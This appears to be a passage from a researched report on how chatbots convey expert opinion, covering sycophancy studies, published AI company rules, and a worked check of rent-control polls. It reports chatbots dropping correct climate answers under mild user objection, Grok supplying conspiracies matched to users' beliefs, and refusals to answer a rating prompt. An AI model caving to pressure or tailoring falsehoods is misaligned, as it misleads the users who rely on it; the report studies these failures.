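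Other companies' products also varied, though over a narrower range. Gemini 3 Pro averaged 15 on the API and 36 on its website. Claude Opus 4.1 gave 25 every time on the API but refused to answer in all 15 website runs, on the grounds that a number would lend the statement scientific credibility. GPT-5.1 Chat refused in nine of 40 API runs. The next version of each gave a score.

Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response. Refusal avoids treating the claim as partly established but doesn't tell the user what biologists think, so it only partly meets the standard of faithful reporting. A better reply would say that biologists accept the opening idea and reject the conclusion, and explain why. The prompt ruled out that reply by requiring a single number with no comment. This also makes the middling scores hard to interpret, since a model might have raised its score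 because biologists accept the opening idea. The study covers one statement, so it is better evidence that verdicts change without notice than that any product favours pseudo-science in general.

In May 2025, Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok whether climate change was an urgent threat. It gave the findings of US government scientists alongside contrarian claims, which he had not seen earlier versions do. When a reporter tried the question, Grok replied that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water", according to E&E News' *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Grok Is Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. ChatGPT and Gemini both answered yes. How urgent a threat is depends partly on values, but the contrarian claims were about facts. Asked about the change, Grok said that xAI had tried to make it politically neutral. A chatbot's account of its own training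 is weak evidence, and xAI did not comment.

Chatbots' accuracy also varies with the language of the question. In November 2026, UNESCO published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a University College London study in which five models answered climate questions in 13 languages. Accuracy averaged 88.6% in English, 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, and 78.3% in Swahili, according to Hindustan Times' *Most AI models abandon climate facts at 1st sign of user pushback*. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), a Russian-language account, reports that the same model gave different answers in different languages to nearly half the questions. What climate scientists think doesn't depend on the asker's language, so when a model's answers conflicted, at least one must have been wrong.

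### When the user disagrees

The same report included an experiment on sycophancy in which researchers asked 15 models about common misconceptions, such as the idea that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. They first introduced themselves as climate scientists, policy advisers or climate sceptics, which alone did not affect accuracy. They then objected to the models' correct answers over several rounds, giving counterarguments that were sometimes invented but plausible. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points (Heath 2026, *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*), and every model gave way on some claims. Often the first objection was enough, even one as mild as "I don't think that's right".

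Press accounts disagree about how often the models gave up correct answers when users objected. Hindustan Times reports that they moved away from correct facts 80% of the time when users mildly disagreed. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims When Challenged* reports that 80% of the answers that changed did so at the first objection. The second version fits the other figures better. If the models had abandoned 80% of their correct answers, accuracy would have fallen by more than 35 points unless it had started below 44%, and the models answered straightforward climate questions correctly about 90% of the time. If accuracy in this experiment also started near 90%, it ended between 55% and 60%. The models therefore kept most of their correct answers, but they were much less reliable for users who argued.

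Minjong Cheon's *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, from July 2026, seems to contradict this. Cheon asked three small, openly available models questions about climate change, vaccine safety and evolution, keeping each question the same while varying the user's accompanying remark from neutral through worried to strongly sceptical. Across 135,000 answers, Cheon counted phrases that asserted the scientific consensus, hedged, or presented two sides as comparable. No model drifted towards false balance. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used nearly three times as many consensus-asserting phrases with a strongly sceptical user as with a neutral one. The increase was less than half as large in Qwen2.5 7B, and the count hardly changed in Mistral 7B.

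Mistral may have stayed steady because it did not detect the user's scepticism. Cheon trained simple classifiers to tell from a model's internal activity whether the user was neutral or strongly sceptical. The classifiers were right every time for Llama and Qwen, but at most 72% of the time for Mistral.

The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest, because they put different kinds of pressure on the models. In the UNESCO experiment, a user's scepticism did no damage until the user contradicted an answer, a step that Cheon's main test did not include. A sceptical remark alongside a question gives the model information about the user, whereas an objection to its answer suggests that it has made a mistake. A 2025 study by Google DeepMind and UCL, which Tom's Guide describes in *Google claims AI models are highly likely to lie when under pressure*, isolated the effect of contradiction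 by having models answer a multiple-choice question and then receive advice from another model. Contradictory advice made them less confident, particularly if it was labelled as coming from an accurate source.

Cheon also ran five-turn conversations in which the user grew more sceptical, and the models' assertiveness became less steady. Llama's average assertiveness score barely changed, from 2.63 to 2.54, but it fell by 0.38 for statements of fact and rose by 0.50 for corrections of myths. Qwen's overall score fell by 0.22 and Mistral's rose by 0.17. Llama's corrections of vaccine myths weakened slightly even within a single turn.

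These findings still partly conflict. Llama corrected climate myths more firmly as the conversation went on, whereas all 15 models in the UNESCO experiment gave way on misconceptions. The studies used different models and different kinds of pressure. Cheon's sceptic ended in openly conspiratorial language, which may make the user's error easy for a model to detect, while the UCL researchers offered plausible arguments. The studies also measured different outcomes. A model that replies "you're right" abandons its answer without any false balance, although Cheon's count of consensus phrases would probably have registered a complete reversal. Neither team tested its models with the other's kind of pressure, so it is impossible to tell which difference matters most.

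A model shouldn't always hold firm when a user objects. As with the dissenting assistants in Tang and Lin's tests, a model that is usually right should reconsider after an objection but seldom change its answer. If a test challenges only correct answers, a model that never changes its answer gets a perfect score. A fairer test would also challenge wrong answers and compare how often the model changes its answer in each case.

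A report of expert opinion should be easier to defend than a verdict, because a user's objection doesn't change how a panel voted. Neither study included questions about how experts divide, so it is unknown whether models stick to such figures when users push back.

A chatbot may change its answers without any argument from the user if the product adapts to the information it has about them. During the COP30 climate summit in late 2025, the group Global Witness tested chatbots using personas of users with either conventional or conspiratorial beliefs. According to its account, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, responses ranged from continuing to share scientific information to encouraging the test users to follow climate deniers. The Nerve's *A solid line-up of truth-tellers* (2025) reports that Grok supplied false claims and conspiracies that matched the user's apparent beliefs.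 In the UNESCO experiment, by contrast, users' introductions made no difference. The results may differ because Global Witness tested whole products, in which the company decides how far to personalise answers, and looked at what the chatbots offered as well as whether their factual answers were correct. Global Witness campaigns on climate change, and few other groups have published tests of this kind.

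### Leaning towards the mainstream

The opposite worry is that chatbots stay too close to the majority view. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather titled a 2025 essay "Consensus machines". Ben McNeil claims that chatbots rarely say "we don't know". He runs a service that provides answers from experts, so he benefits if people distrust chatbots, but other people's results partly support his claim. In Gürdal and Torul's test, 15 models answered "uncertain" about half as often as the economists who gave an opinion. The chatbots in the BMJ Open audit offered few caveats, and Perplexity's search mode used highly confident language on nearly every debate question.

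These results are inconclusive. Gürdal and Torul made their models pick an answer, which discourages "we don't know". The deep research modes in DeepTRACE gave less confident answers, and fewer than 20% of their answers were both one-sided and very confident. How cautious the answers are also depends on the product and version, as Grok's changing verdicts show.

Favouring the mainstream view does little harm on the questions used in the pressure tests, because nearly all climate scientists agree that humans are warming the planet. It would do more harm on the question of whether skipping breakfast is dangerous, because 40 of the 100 researchers on the panel don't accept the majority view. If a user remarks that the danger is probably exaggerated, a chatbot that reacts as Llama did to climate sceptics will insist on the majority view more strongly than before. A more compliant chatbot would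 drop that view altogether. In either case, the user would be worse informed than if they had not given an opinion.

"We don't know" would also be wrong, at least as a description of expert opinion, because most of the panel has taken a side. A chatbot can instead use the phrase to mean that it has found no survey of researchers, which would be accurate for most questions about diet.

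## Rules written by AI companies, governments and Wikipedia

AI developers have to decide in advance how a chatbot should handle unsettled questions. Several now publish some of their rules, and since 2025 the US government has set conditions for the language models it buys. Wikipedia's volunteer editors faced the same problem much earlier, since they write about disputes that few of them are qualified to judge.

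### Due weight on Wikipedia

Wikipedia's due weight policy requires an article to cover the significant views published in reliable sources, each in proportion to its prominence in those sources. A view's popularity among readers or editors doesn't count. Editors judge prominence partly by how easily they can document a view. They can support a majority view from standard reference works, and they can name well-known supporters of a sizeable minority view. A view with hardly any supporters usually gets no space, except in an article about the view itself.

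Wikipedia's policy relies on reliable sources rather than counting experts or weighing studies, though the results often resemble a faithful report of expert opinion. Suppose editors find 20 good review articles on breakfast and weight, of which 16 accept the claim and four reject it. An article that divided its space four to one would match the split among members of the invented panel who took a side. But it would leave out the 25 members who were unsure, and a single team might have written ten of the 16 reviews that accept the claim.

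The result also depends on which sources Wikipedia's editors trust. Since 2018 they have kept a public list that sorts frequently disputed sources into five categories, though they can still reject a well-rated source and sometimes use a poorly rated one. In September 2022, one editor added the words "in reliable sources" to a sentence about weighing views, arguing that unreliable sources have no weight. Another removed the words, objecting that a view's prominence doesn't depend on whether some editors call a source reliable.

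The first editor's wording is safer for questions of fact. Without it, a claim could get space just because thousands of poor websites repeat it. But it gives the people who rate sources a lot of influence over how divided a subject looks. That is tolerable if they rate an outlet on its record across many subjects, but circular if they mark it down for its position on the dispute.

Wikipedia relies on argument between editors to correct such mistakes. Studies have found that its political articles are at least as neutral as comparable sources when they have many editors with opposing views, but are more likely to reflect the editors' leanings when the editors are few or like-minded. A chatbot's answer has no other editors to correct it.

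Wikipedia's due weight rule is also deliberately slow to reflect new evidence. Editors may not publish their own analysis, so a large new trial on breakfast would get little space until reviewers had discussed it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, a public document, as the company's formal framework for how its models should behave. The first version, from May 2024, resembled Wikipedia's policy. In it, OpenAI asked models to describe significant views and give each one attention in proportion to its acceptance and support, but did not specify whose acceptance counted.

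*On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that popular opinion seemed to determine both how much attention a view gets and whether it is treated as true. A reply called OpenAI's approach "well-intentioned but crude" and proposed making the model more aware of the difference between facts and values. The objection is fair when the public and experts disagree. If "acceptance" means acceptance by the whole public, a model should give astrology considerable respectful attention, because many people believe in it.

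In February 2025 OpenAI revised its rule to put more emphasis on evidence and less on acceptance. Under the revision, models should describe significant views fairly, particularly those with reliable evidence behind them, and explain minority opinions without implying that they are equally supported. Models should present a range of views where there is no scientific or moral consensus. This is mainly a weight-of-evidence standard, in which expert consensus determines whether a model needs to present several views. A model would still have to decide whether agreement among 60 in 100 nutrition researchers is a consensus.

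OpenAI's rule "Assume an objective point of view" is only a default. In *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi lists it as a user-level rule in the 2025 version, so a user or the developer of an app built on the model can override it. "Do not lie" is at the same level. A person preparing for a debate needs to be able to ask for one side, but someone using another company's app may not know that the company has switched the default off.

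### Anthropic's constitution for Claude

Anthropic announced *Claude's Constitution*, its current rules for its Claude models, in January 2026. The document asks Claude to hold each claim with as much confidence as the evidence and good reasoning support, even when official scientific or government bodies take a different position. Anthropic also wants Claude to disagree with experts when it has good reason to, and considers it dishonest to give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy.

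Of the company texts, this one adopts the weight-of-evidence standard most plainly. The main difficulty with that standard also applies here, since there is no record of how often a model is right when it disagrees with the experts.

Other passages favour reporting opinion. Anthropic wants Claude to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. It also wants Claude to be wary of promoting its own views, because it talks to so many people that nudging them could make everyone think alike. Dellsén's argument for expert autonomy raises a similar worry about a system whose verdicts everyone adopts. Anthropic's rule against deception also covers selective emphasis and statements that are technically true but misleading. Saying "experts agree" about a panel that split 60, 25 and 15 would break this rule.

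Anthropic may publish some of its specific guidelines but use others mainly in training, so part of its rulebook may never be public. One guideline it says it might write would cover how to weigh search results of differing reliability. For a question about diet, such a guideline could matter more than anything in Anthropic's constitution.

### xAI, Google and Meta

xAI began publishing the system prompts for its chatbot Grok in May 2025, after an unauthorised change had made Grok bring up claims about white people in South Africa in unrelated conversations. The published prompt told Grok to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or media. In July xAI added instructions to look for sources representing all sides of a controversial question and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. Another line told Grok not to shy away from politically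 incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI removed it within days, after Grok had posted antisemitic messages.

These prompts come closest to a weight-of-evidence standard, but they give more guidance on whom to distrust than on how to weigh evidence. The instruction on media applies only to "subjective" viewpoints, so a model has to classify a newspaper's "most researchers accept this" as a viewpoint or a fact. If it treats the sentence as a viewpoint, it discards a possibly accurate report of expert opinion. Looking for all sides also doesn't prevent false balance, since a trade association and a medical academy each count as a side.

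Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app prohibit factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances. These include medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus or with evidence-based practice. Conflict with either expert opinion or the weight of evidence is therefore enough to break the rule, but Google applies this standard only to harmful medical claims. On politics and other divisive subjects, Google asks for a balanced presentation of several points of view.

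Meta has said less in public. When it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, it wrote that it wanted them to understand and articulate both sides of a contentious issue. That goal sets no standard for disputed facts. In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta rulebook, which Meta confirmed was genuine. One example in it allowed a chatbot to recommend healing crystals for advanced colon cancer, because no policy required the information to be accurate.

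### The US government's "truth-seeking" requirement

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed the executive order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which covers only language models that federal agencies buy. It requires these models to be ideologically neutral and truth-seeking. To meet the truth-seeking requirement, models must be truthful when users want facts or analysis, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory".

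The truth-seeking requirement is closest to the weight-of-evidence standard, though it also refers briefly to reliable sources. It doesn't mention expert opinion. A model would probably comply if it accurately reported that an expert panel was divided, since the division is one sign that the information is contradictory. It would probably also comply if it called the evidence uncertain and never mentioned researchers.

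In its December 2025 guidance, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agency spending, told agencies to write both principles into contracts for language models and to update their buying procedures by 11 March 2026. At a minimum, agencies must get documents from the seller, such as an acceptable use policy and a summary of how the model works, and give users a way to report bad answers. They may also ask for test results. In March 2026 the General Services Administration, which buys on behalf of many agencies, proposed a standard contract clause that included the neutrality requirement.

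Under this arrangement, the buyer judges whether a model is truthful, which is a problem when the buyer is a party to the dispute. In November 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention changed its website to state that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not evidence-based. No new study had overturned the earlier ones, and medical societies and most specialists rejected the change. A model that deferred to official bodies would have had to change its answer immediately. Anthropic's wording about official bodies would let a model keep agreeing with the researchers in this case, though the wording might look like encouragement to contrarians.

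### One question under each rule

Evidence and expert opinion point the same way on vaccines and autism, but salt is a harder case. The World Health Organization recommends that adults eat less than 2 grams of sodium a day, about a teaspoon of salt, and the US government's limit is 2.3 grams. In 2014 Martin O'Donnell and colleagues reported that, among more than 100,000 people in 17 countries, deaths and heart disease were least common at an estimated sodium intake of 3 to 6 grams a day. Critics replied that a single urine sample is a poor measure of what somebody usually eats, and that people who are already ill may eat less salt.

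Suppose a healthy adult asks whether getting below 2 grams will protect her heart. The table gives the answer each text seems to call for. These answers are inferred from the rules, not taken from real chatbots.

| Text | Closest standard | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia's due weight policy | Reliable sources | Health bodies recommend it; some researchers dispute the benefit at low intakes |
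| OpenAI's Model Spec, February 2025 | Weight of evidence, with consensus as a check | Cutting high intakes has good support; below 2 grams the evidence is weaker and researchers differ |
| Anthropic's constitution, 2026 | Weight of evidence | The benefit at that level is uncertain for a healthy adult, whatever the official target |
| Grok's prompt, July 2025 | Weight of evidence, with little trust in media | The official target is in dispute, with each side's case |
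| Google's Gemini guidelines | Medical consensus or evidence | Follow the official advice, if Google counts it as the consensus |
| US executive order, July 2025 | Weight of evidence | The information is contradictory |

Wikipedia and Anthropic differ most. Wikipedia's guideline on medical sources ranks reviews and the statements of major health bodies above single studies, so the WHO's position would come first and O'Donnell's study might get a sentence. Anthropic's rules would let Claude start with the doubts about the WHO's position. Which answer serves the asker better depends on whether Claude has weighed the studies well, and she can't tell whether it has.

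Grok's instructions carry the greatest risk of false balance here, because salt producers are a party to the dispute and an answer could give them equal standing. Google's rule is hard to apply because reasonable reviewers could disagree about whether a WHO target that many researchers question is "established medical consensus".

A model could comply with all of these texts without telling the asker how many nutrition researchers take each side, or that nobody has surveyed them. Trinquart's count of publications for and against cutting salt is about the closest available figure, but it covers salt reduction in general, not the 2-gram target. Omitting it would not violate any of the texts, although Anthropic's wish that Claude volunteer useful information is a reason to include it.

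### What a written rule can't show

An AI model can break its developer's published rules. Anthropic acknowledges that training is difficult and that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, which it wrote for its general-access models but not for some specialised ones. In a post on political even-handedness, Anthropic says it puts the desired behaviours into Claude's system prompt and rewards them in training. It says the system prompt is "not a foolproof method" but can make a substantial difference.

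OpenAI has tried to measure how closely its models follow its rules by checking their answers to a set of difficult prompts. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* reports significant improvement over the company's best system from the previous May, with "significant room for growth". OpenAI believes most of the gain came from better training, but some may have come from changes to the rules. A company can raise its score without changing its model's answers by rewriting a rule to fit them, so an outside tester would need to hold the rules fixed.

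Another weakness of published prompts is that the product may not be running them. Scarso and colleagues recorded a change in Grok's ratings on its website in late 2025. xAI did not announce the change, and the prompt it had published that July gave readers no reason to expect it.

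## How a lay user can check a claim about what experts think

Even if a company publishes good rules and mostly sticks to them, a user can't tell whether a particular answer follows them. Claims about expert opinion are easier to check than most. Someone who has never studied economics can't judge whether rent control reduces the supply of housing, but she can check the claim that "most economists think it doesn't help". She needs to find out which economists answered, what they were asked and how they voted, and calculate the percentage. Goldman counted agreement among experts as one of a novice's five sources of evidence, and a novice can check that agreement herself if somebody has recorded the experts' answers.

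### One claim, checked against the record

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about rent control, meaning laws that limit what landlords can charge or how fast they can raise rents. The chatbot replies, "About 95% of economists oppose rent control, according to a University of Chicago poll." This example is invented, but people have made similar mistakes in print.

The user first needs the original question. The Clark Center lists its polls with their wording, and searching for the panel's older name, IGM, can also help. In the panel's rent control poll, economists said whether they agreed that local limits on rent increases, such as those in New York and San Francisco, had improved "the amount and quality of broadly affordable rental housing" over the previous three decades.

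The user can then check who answered. The Clark Center's *Rent Control* page lists 41 economists and shows that three did not answer. *Evidence on Rent Control*, published by American Experiment, a think tank that opposes rent control, reports that 81% disagreed with the statement and 2% agreed. On a panel of 41, that is 33 who disagreed and one who agreed, which leaves four who were uncertain or had no opinion, besides the three who did not answer. Among the 38 who answered, 87% disagreed.

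Neither figure is 95%. The chatbot's number probably comes from the confidence-weighted results, in which case it is real but wrongly described. PolicyEd's *No Vacancy*, an explainer from the Hoover Institution, reports that 52% strongly disagreed, 43% disagreed and 1% agreed, without saying that the shares are weighted.

The word "oppose" is a bigger mistake. The poll didn't ask whether rent control was a good policy. An economist could disagree that it had improved the housing supply and still support it because it lets existing tenants stay in their homes. In a blog post, *Economists*, the economist J. W. Mason complains that asking only about supply separates the question from the policy debate in a way that favours orthodox economics. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the result as a verdict on the policy. The panel's comments also go beyond supply. Pinelopi Goldberg of Yale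 wrote that price controls discourage new supply, but that without rent control only the top 1% would be left in Manhattan.

Finally, the user should check the date. The Clark Center dates the poll to 7 February 2012, but the chatbot gave no date. A corrected reply would be: "In 2012, 33 of 41 prominent US economists disagreed that local rent limits had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing, and one agreed." The chatbot was right that most economists on the panel thought rent control hadn't helped, but almost everything else in its claim was wrong.

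### How the result changes as people repeat it

The user might have stopped at the first web page that seemed to confirm the chatbot's answer. Several pages about this poll contain mistakes that a reader can catch only by checking the original.

Northwest Apartment Investor's *Panel of 41 U.S. Economic Experts* (2017), a blog post for property investors, dates the poll results to 7 February 2017, five years too late. According to its title, the panel said that rent control has a negative impact, but an economist who thought it made no difference would also have disagreed with the poll's statement. A post on the economics website Econlib (2012), published days after the poll, claimed that all of the economists had disagreed, although one had agreed and others were uncertain or didn't answer.

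In the Fortune article *Zohran Mamdani’s signature housing policy is widely loathed by economists*, Roytburg (2025) wrote that economists "universally" hate rent control. Her evidence was that only 2% of the 2012 panel had agreed with the statement. But 2% agreement doesn't mean 98% disagreement, because some members were uncertain or gave no answer. The article was also about a new plan to freeze rents in New York, which the panel had not considered.

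Academic researchers have made the same kind of mistake. *Why Do People Demand Rent Control?* (Müller and Gsottbauer, 2021) describes an experiment with about 4,000 people in Germany. The researchers told one group that more than 80% of the economists in the poll "oppose rent control" because of its mostly negative effects on the housing market. This lowered the group's support by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, roughly twice as much as telling people about a study of rent control's effects. Three weeks later, the change remained only among people who trusted the information. Some of it may have come from the word "oppose", which makes economists sound as if they had judged the policy as a whole.

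In 2000 the economist Paul Krugman wrote in the New York Times that 93% of the American Economic Association's members agreed that a ceiling on rents reduces the quality and quantity of housing. Pulsenomics' *The Cost of Rent Control is (Still) Too Damn High* (2015) reports that the survey behind this figure went to 1,350 economists in 1990 and 464 replied. The 93% is the share of those 464 who agreed, with or without qualifications, so about 430 people agreed, or 32% of those asked. The economists who didn't reply may well have held similar views, but nobody knows.

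### Counting the votes in a newer poll

Since 2012 the Clark Center has asked its US panel about two newer proposals, a national 5% cap on annual rent increases by large landlords and a four-year rent freeze in New York. The table lists those results alongside the older ones.

| Survey | Statement | Who was on the panel or replied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 survey | Rent ceilings reduce the quantity and quality of housing | 464 of 1,350 US economists | 93% agreed, some with qualifications |
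| Clark Center, 2012 | Local limits on rent increases have improved affordable housing | 41 panel members | 81% disagreed, 2% agreed |
| Clark Center, 2024 | A 5% cap would make middle-income Americans substantially better off | US panel | 74% disagreed, 16% were uncertain, 2% agreed |
| Clark Center, New York | A freeze would substantially improve the availability of affordable housing | 45 panel members | 71% disagreed, 13% were uncertain, 7% agreed |

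A lay user can easily check the New York result on the Clark Center's *Housing in New York* page, which lists every vote and confidence rating. Of the 45 members, 13 strongly disagreed, 19 disagreed, six were uncertain, three agreed and four did not answer. The 32 who disagreed make up 71% of all members and 78% of the 41 who answered. Their confidence ratings add up to 225 of a total 260 points, or 87%. A chatbot that gave any of these three percentages would be reporting the poll accurately as long as it also said how the percentage was calculated.

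A lay user can catch a mislabelled figure by adding up the shares. *Rent Controls and One-armed Economists*, the Clark Center's article about the 5% cap, describes its poll results as weighted by confidence. Weighted shares should add up to 100%, because weighting drops the members who didn't answer. The shares for one statement do, but those for the statement in the table add up to only 92%. They are probably shares of the whole panel, which would mean that even the organisation that ran the poll mislabelled its results.

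The comments are worth reading too, especially in a small panel. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, noticed that one economist's comment in a poll on presidential influence over monetary policy contradicted his vote, apparently because he had misread the question. Correcting his vote raised agreement from 94% to over 96%. In the New York poll, Christopher Udry of Northwestern University agreed that the freeze would help and added, "For the short run, this should work." Several members who disagreed also said existing tenants would benefit. They differed from him partly over the word "availability", since a tenant who already has an apartment doesn't need to find one.

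A result on one question also doesn't carry over to a similar one. In the same New York poll, Goldberg disagreed both that the freeze would improve availability and that it would substantially deter private investment. Econlib's *The Consensus on Price Controls* reports a vote on whether controls like those of the 1970s could reduce US inflation within a year. Only 25 of 43 panel members disagreed, and ten agreed. A chatbot that used the rent control poll to claim that "economists overwhelmingly reject price controls" would be wrong about the inflation question.

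A user can check whether a separate group of experts gave similar answers. The New Zealand Initiative's *Finding consensus* describes a New Zealand panel that answered questions taken from the Chicago polls. Of its members, 82% said that rent controls had not improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. This makes it less likely that the Chicago result depends on who was on the American panel, although economists in both countries read much the same studies.

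### Asking for a source and opening it

The natural first check is to ask the chatbot where its percentage came from. A reply such as "a 2012 poll of 41 economists by the University of Chicago" is useful because the user can look for that poll. If the reply is only "various surveys," the user should treat the percentage as a guess.

However, the chatbot's explanation is only a starting point. A model that answered without searching can produce a plausible reference afterwards, and one that searched may name the wrong document. Whoever configured the chatbot may also have told it to hide its sources, as the researchers did with the fringe physics papers.

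The best everyday check is to open the source and trace the claim back to whoever asked the experts. If the chatbot had linked to Roytburg's article, the user would have found a reputable publication that appeared to confirm that economists are united, and would have needed one more search to trace the article's evidence back to the poll. A user with little time can look for the number of respondents and a date, because a page that gives neither is repeating someone else's claim.

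A chatbot can also link to a real poll that doesn't support its claim. A user can catch this by comparing the poll's exact question with the chatbot's wording, as with "oppose" above. This takes more care than checking the percentage, but it doesn't require any knowledge of economics.

### Statements by official bodies

On health and climate questions, the cited source is more often a report or guideline from an official body. A user who opens it can confirm what the body concluded, but not what percentage of experts agree with it.

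The wording again matters most. In 2023 the World Health Organization (WHO) advised against using non-sugar sweeteners to control weight, but it made the recommendation "conditional" because people who use sweeteners may differ from people who don't in ways that affect their health. If a chatbot answered "the WHO has concluded that sweeteners don't help you lose weight", a user could open the guideline and see that the answer left out this qualification. A user can also check whether a statement has changed recently and whether similar bodies in other countries agree. These checks would have helped anyone relying on the US government's web page on vaccines and autism after it changed in 2025.

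### Tools that count papers

The academic search engine Consensus has a feature called the Consensus Meter for yes-or-no questions. A language model reads the papers that the search ranked as most relevant and classifies their answers, and the meter shows the share of papers giving each answer. The display looks like a poll and is easy to misread, because it counts papers rather than experts and the sample is small.

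Rent control shows how the two kinds of count differ. *Rent Control Effects through the Lens of Empirical Research* (Kholodilin, 2024) reviews the studies of its effects. According to Smart Cities Dive, a trade news site, 11 of 16 studies found that rent control reduced new construction, and 12 of 16 found that it reduced the overall supply of housing. A meter based on the overall supply studies would show 75%, which happens to be close to the 81% of economists who disagreed in 2012. But reclassifying one study would move the meter by about six points.

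The studies that found no reduction may also be consistent with the others. *How Rent-Control Intensity Relates to Tenant Outcomes in California Cities, 2010–2019*, a policy brief from American University, found no robust evidence that stronger rent control substantially changed how many new rental homes a city gained. It suggests the reason may be California's state rules, which exempt some homes and let landlords reset the rent when a tenant leaves. A strict law elsewhere could still reduce construction, but a meter would show the two findings as a disagreement.

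A meter that counts the papers on each side of a question is poor evidence of what most experts think. It is more useful as a reading list, because someone who opens two papers from each side can learn why they differ.

### Asking again, and asking other chatbots

A user who can't find any source can still test whether the chatbot is consistent. She might ask, in separate conversations, "What share of economists think rent control helps?" and "What share of economists think rent control does harm?" The conversations should be separate because a chatbot tends to stay consistent with its earlier answers. The two shares, plus the share of economists who are unsure, should add up to about 100%. If in one conversation a chatbot gives 80% as the share of economists who reject a statement, and in another it gives 50%, at least one figure is wrong by 15 points or more.

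Agreement between the two replies shows much less, because wrong percentages can be just as consistent, as they were in the tests on surveys of security workers. Asking for each side's best reasons is still worthwhile, because it may bring up an argument the user can look into.

Asking several chatbots is a limited check because they often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question has four options, one of them right, models that erred at random would give the same wrong answer only a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies built them.

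Agreement between two chatbots is weaker evidence when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each is right on 80% of four-option questions. If their errors were unrelated, they would both be right 64% of the time and share the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, so an answer they agreed on would be right 98% of the time. Suppose instead that both are wrong on 12% of questions, and that they choose the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases. They would then both be right 72% of the time and share a wrong answer 7.2% of the time, so an answer they agreed on would be right about 91% of the time. That is better than the 80% from one chatbot, but it still means an error about one time in 11. The gain is probably smaller on obscure questions, where models learned from the same few websites.

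Chatbots share many of the same mistakes, so two that disagree are more informative than two that agree. Disagreement shows the user that at least one is wrong and that she needs to check the original record. Asking a third chatbot would not settle the matter, because it could be repeating a shared mistake.

### How many people check

Few people seem to open the sources that AI systems cite. The Pew Research Center analysed the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When a Google search produced an AI summary, users clicked a link inside the summary in 1% of visits and an ordinary search result in 8%. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits.

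This figure comes from a search engine, where many questions are trivial. People may check more when they ask a chatbot about their health, and some check by running a new search instead of clicking a link. Still, a source that almost nobody opens protects users mainly if the few who open it can report mistakes. If 10,000 people read the same wrong summary and 1% follow the link, about 100 could notice the error.

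People are poor at recognising a wrong answer by reading it. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) had 80 people judge whether claims were true. People who read a language model's explanations were about as accurate as people who read passages from a search engine, and they were faster. But they relied too much on the explanations that were wrong. Showing people the model's arguments both for and against a claim reduced this over-reliance, but didn't make them significantly more accurate than those who read the search passages.

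Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in *What large language models know and what people think they know*, found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answer even when the extra length did not make it more accurate. An answer with a poll, a date and several percentages might gain trust for the same reason, even from users who never look at the poll. But those details also let anyone who checks them catch an error.

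### When there is no survey

Experts are seldom surveyed about everyday health questions. If a chatbot says that "most nutrition researchers" think skipping breakfast causes weight gain, a user can ask which survey it means. If it can't name one she can find, the claim is best read as meaning that the text the chatbot learned from or found online mostly supported that view.

She can then look for a guideline from a national health body or a medical society, and note its date and how strongly its advice is worded. If it doesn't mention breakfast, that is a weak sign that the evidence hasn't persuaded its writers, though they may not have considered the question. The next best source is a recent systematic review, whose summary usually describes the quality of the studies. If a second review reaches a different conclusion, that is a reason to doubt any claim that experts agree.

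A doctor or dietitian can also help, mainly because they know the user's circumstances. One professional's opinion doesn't show what most experts think, but the user can ask whether colleagues would give the same advice.

How much checking is worthwhile depends on the decision. Someone wondering whether to eat breakfast can try both eating it and skipping it for a month at little risk. But if a chatbot tells someone that "most experts" no longer recommend a drug she takes, she should talk to whoever prescribed it before acting on the claim, even if the chatbot cites a real source.

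### What a checkable answer contains

A chatbot could save its users most of this work. To be checkable, an answer about expert opinion needs to supply:

- The source: the name of the survey or assessment and a link to the original, not to an article about it.
- The population: which experts answered, how many there were, and how somebody chose them.
- The date of the survey and the question in its original terms.
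- The shares who agreed, disagreed, were unsure or didn't answer, with the total they refer to.
- The strongest reason that the minority gives, in a form its supporters would accept.

On rent control, such an answer might read: "In February 2012 the University of Chicago's Clark Center asked 41 prominent US economists whether local limits on rent increases had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing. Thirty-three disagreed, one agreed, four were uncertain or had no opinion, and three didn't answer. The poll didn't ask whether they supported rent control. By contrast, a study of Californian cities found no clear evidence that stronger limits reduced building, though the state exempts many homes from rent control."

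That is about 80 words, and a user in a hurry could get the first two sentences and a link. She can also check each part. If the chatbot invented the poll, she won't find it when she searches, and if the percentage is wrong, she can catch the error by counting the votes. The minority's reason is the hardest part to confirm, because she has to judge whether the chatbot chose the best one. Panel members' comments help where they exist.

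On breakfast, the chatbot could answer, "I found no survey of nutrition researchers on this question, so I can't tell you what share of them think skipping breakfast causes weight gain." It could then summarise the best review it found, with its publication date. A user can partly check even this answer by looking for such a survey, since finding one would prove the answer wrong.
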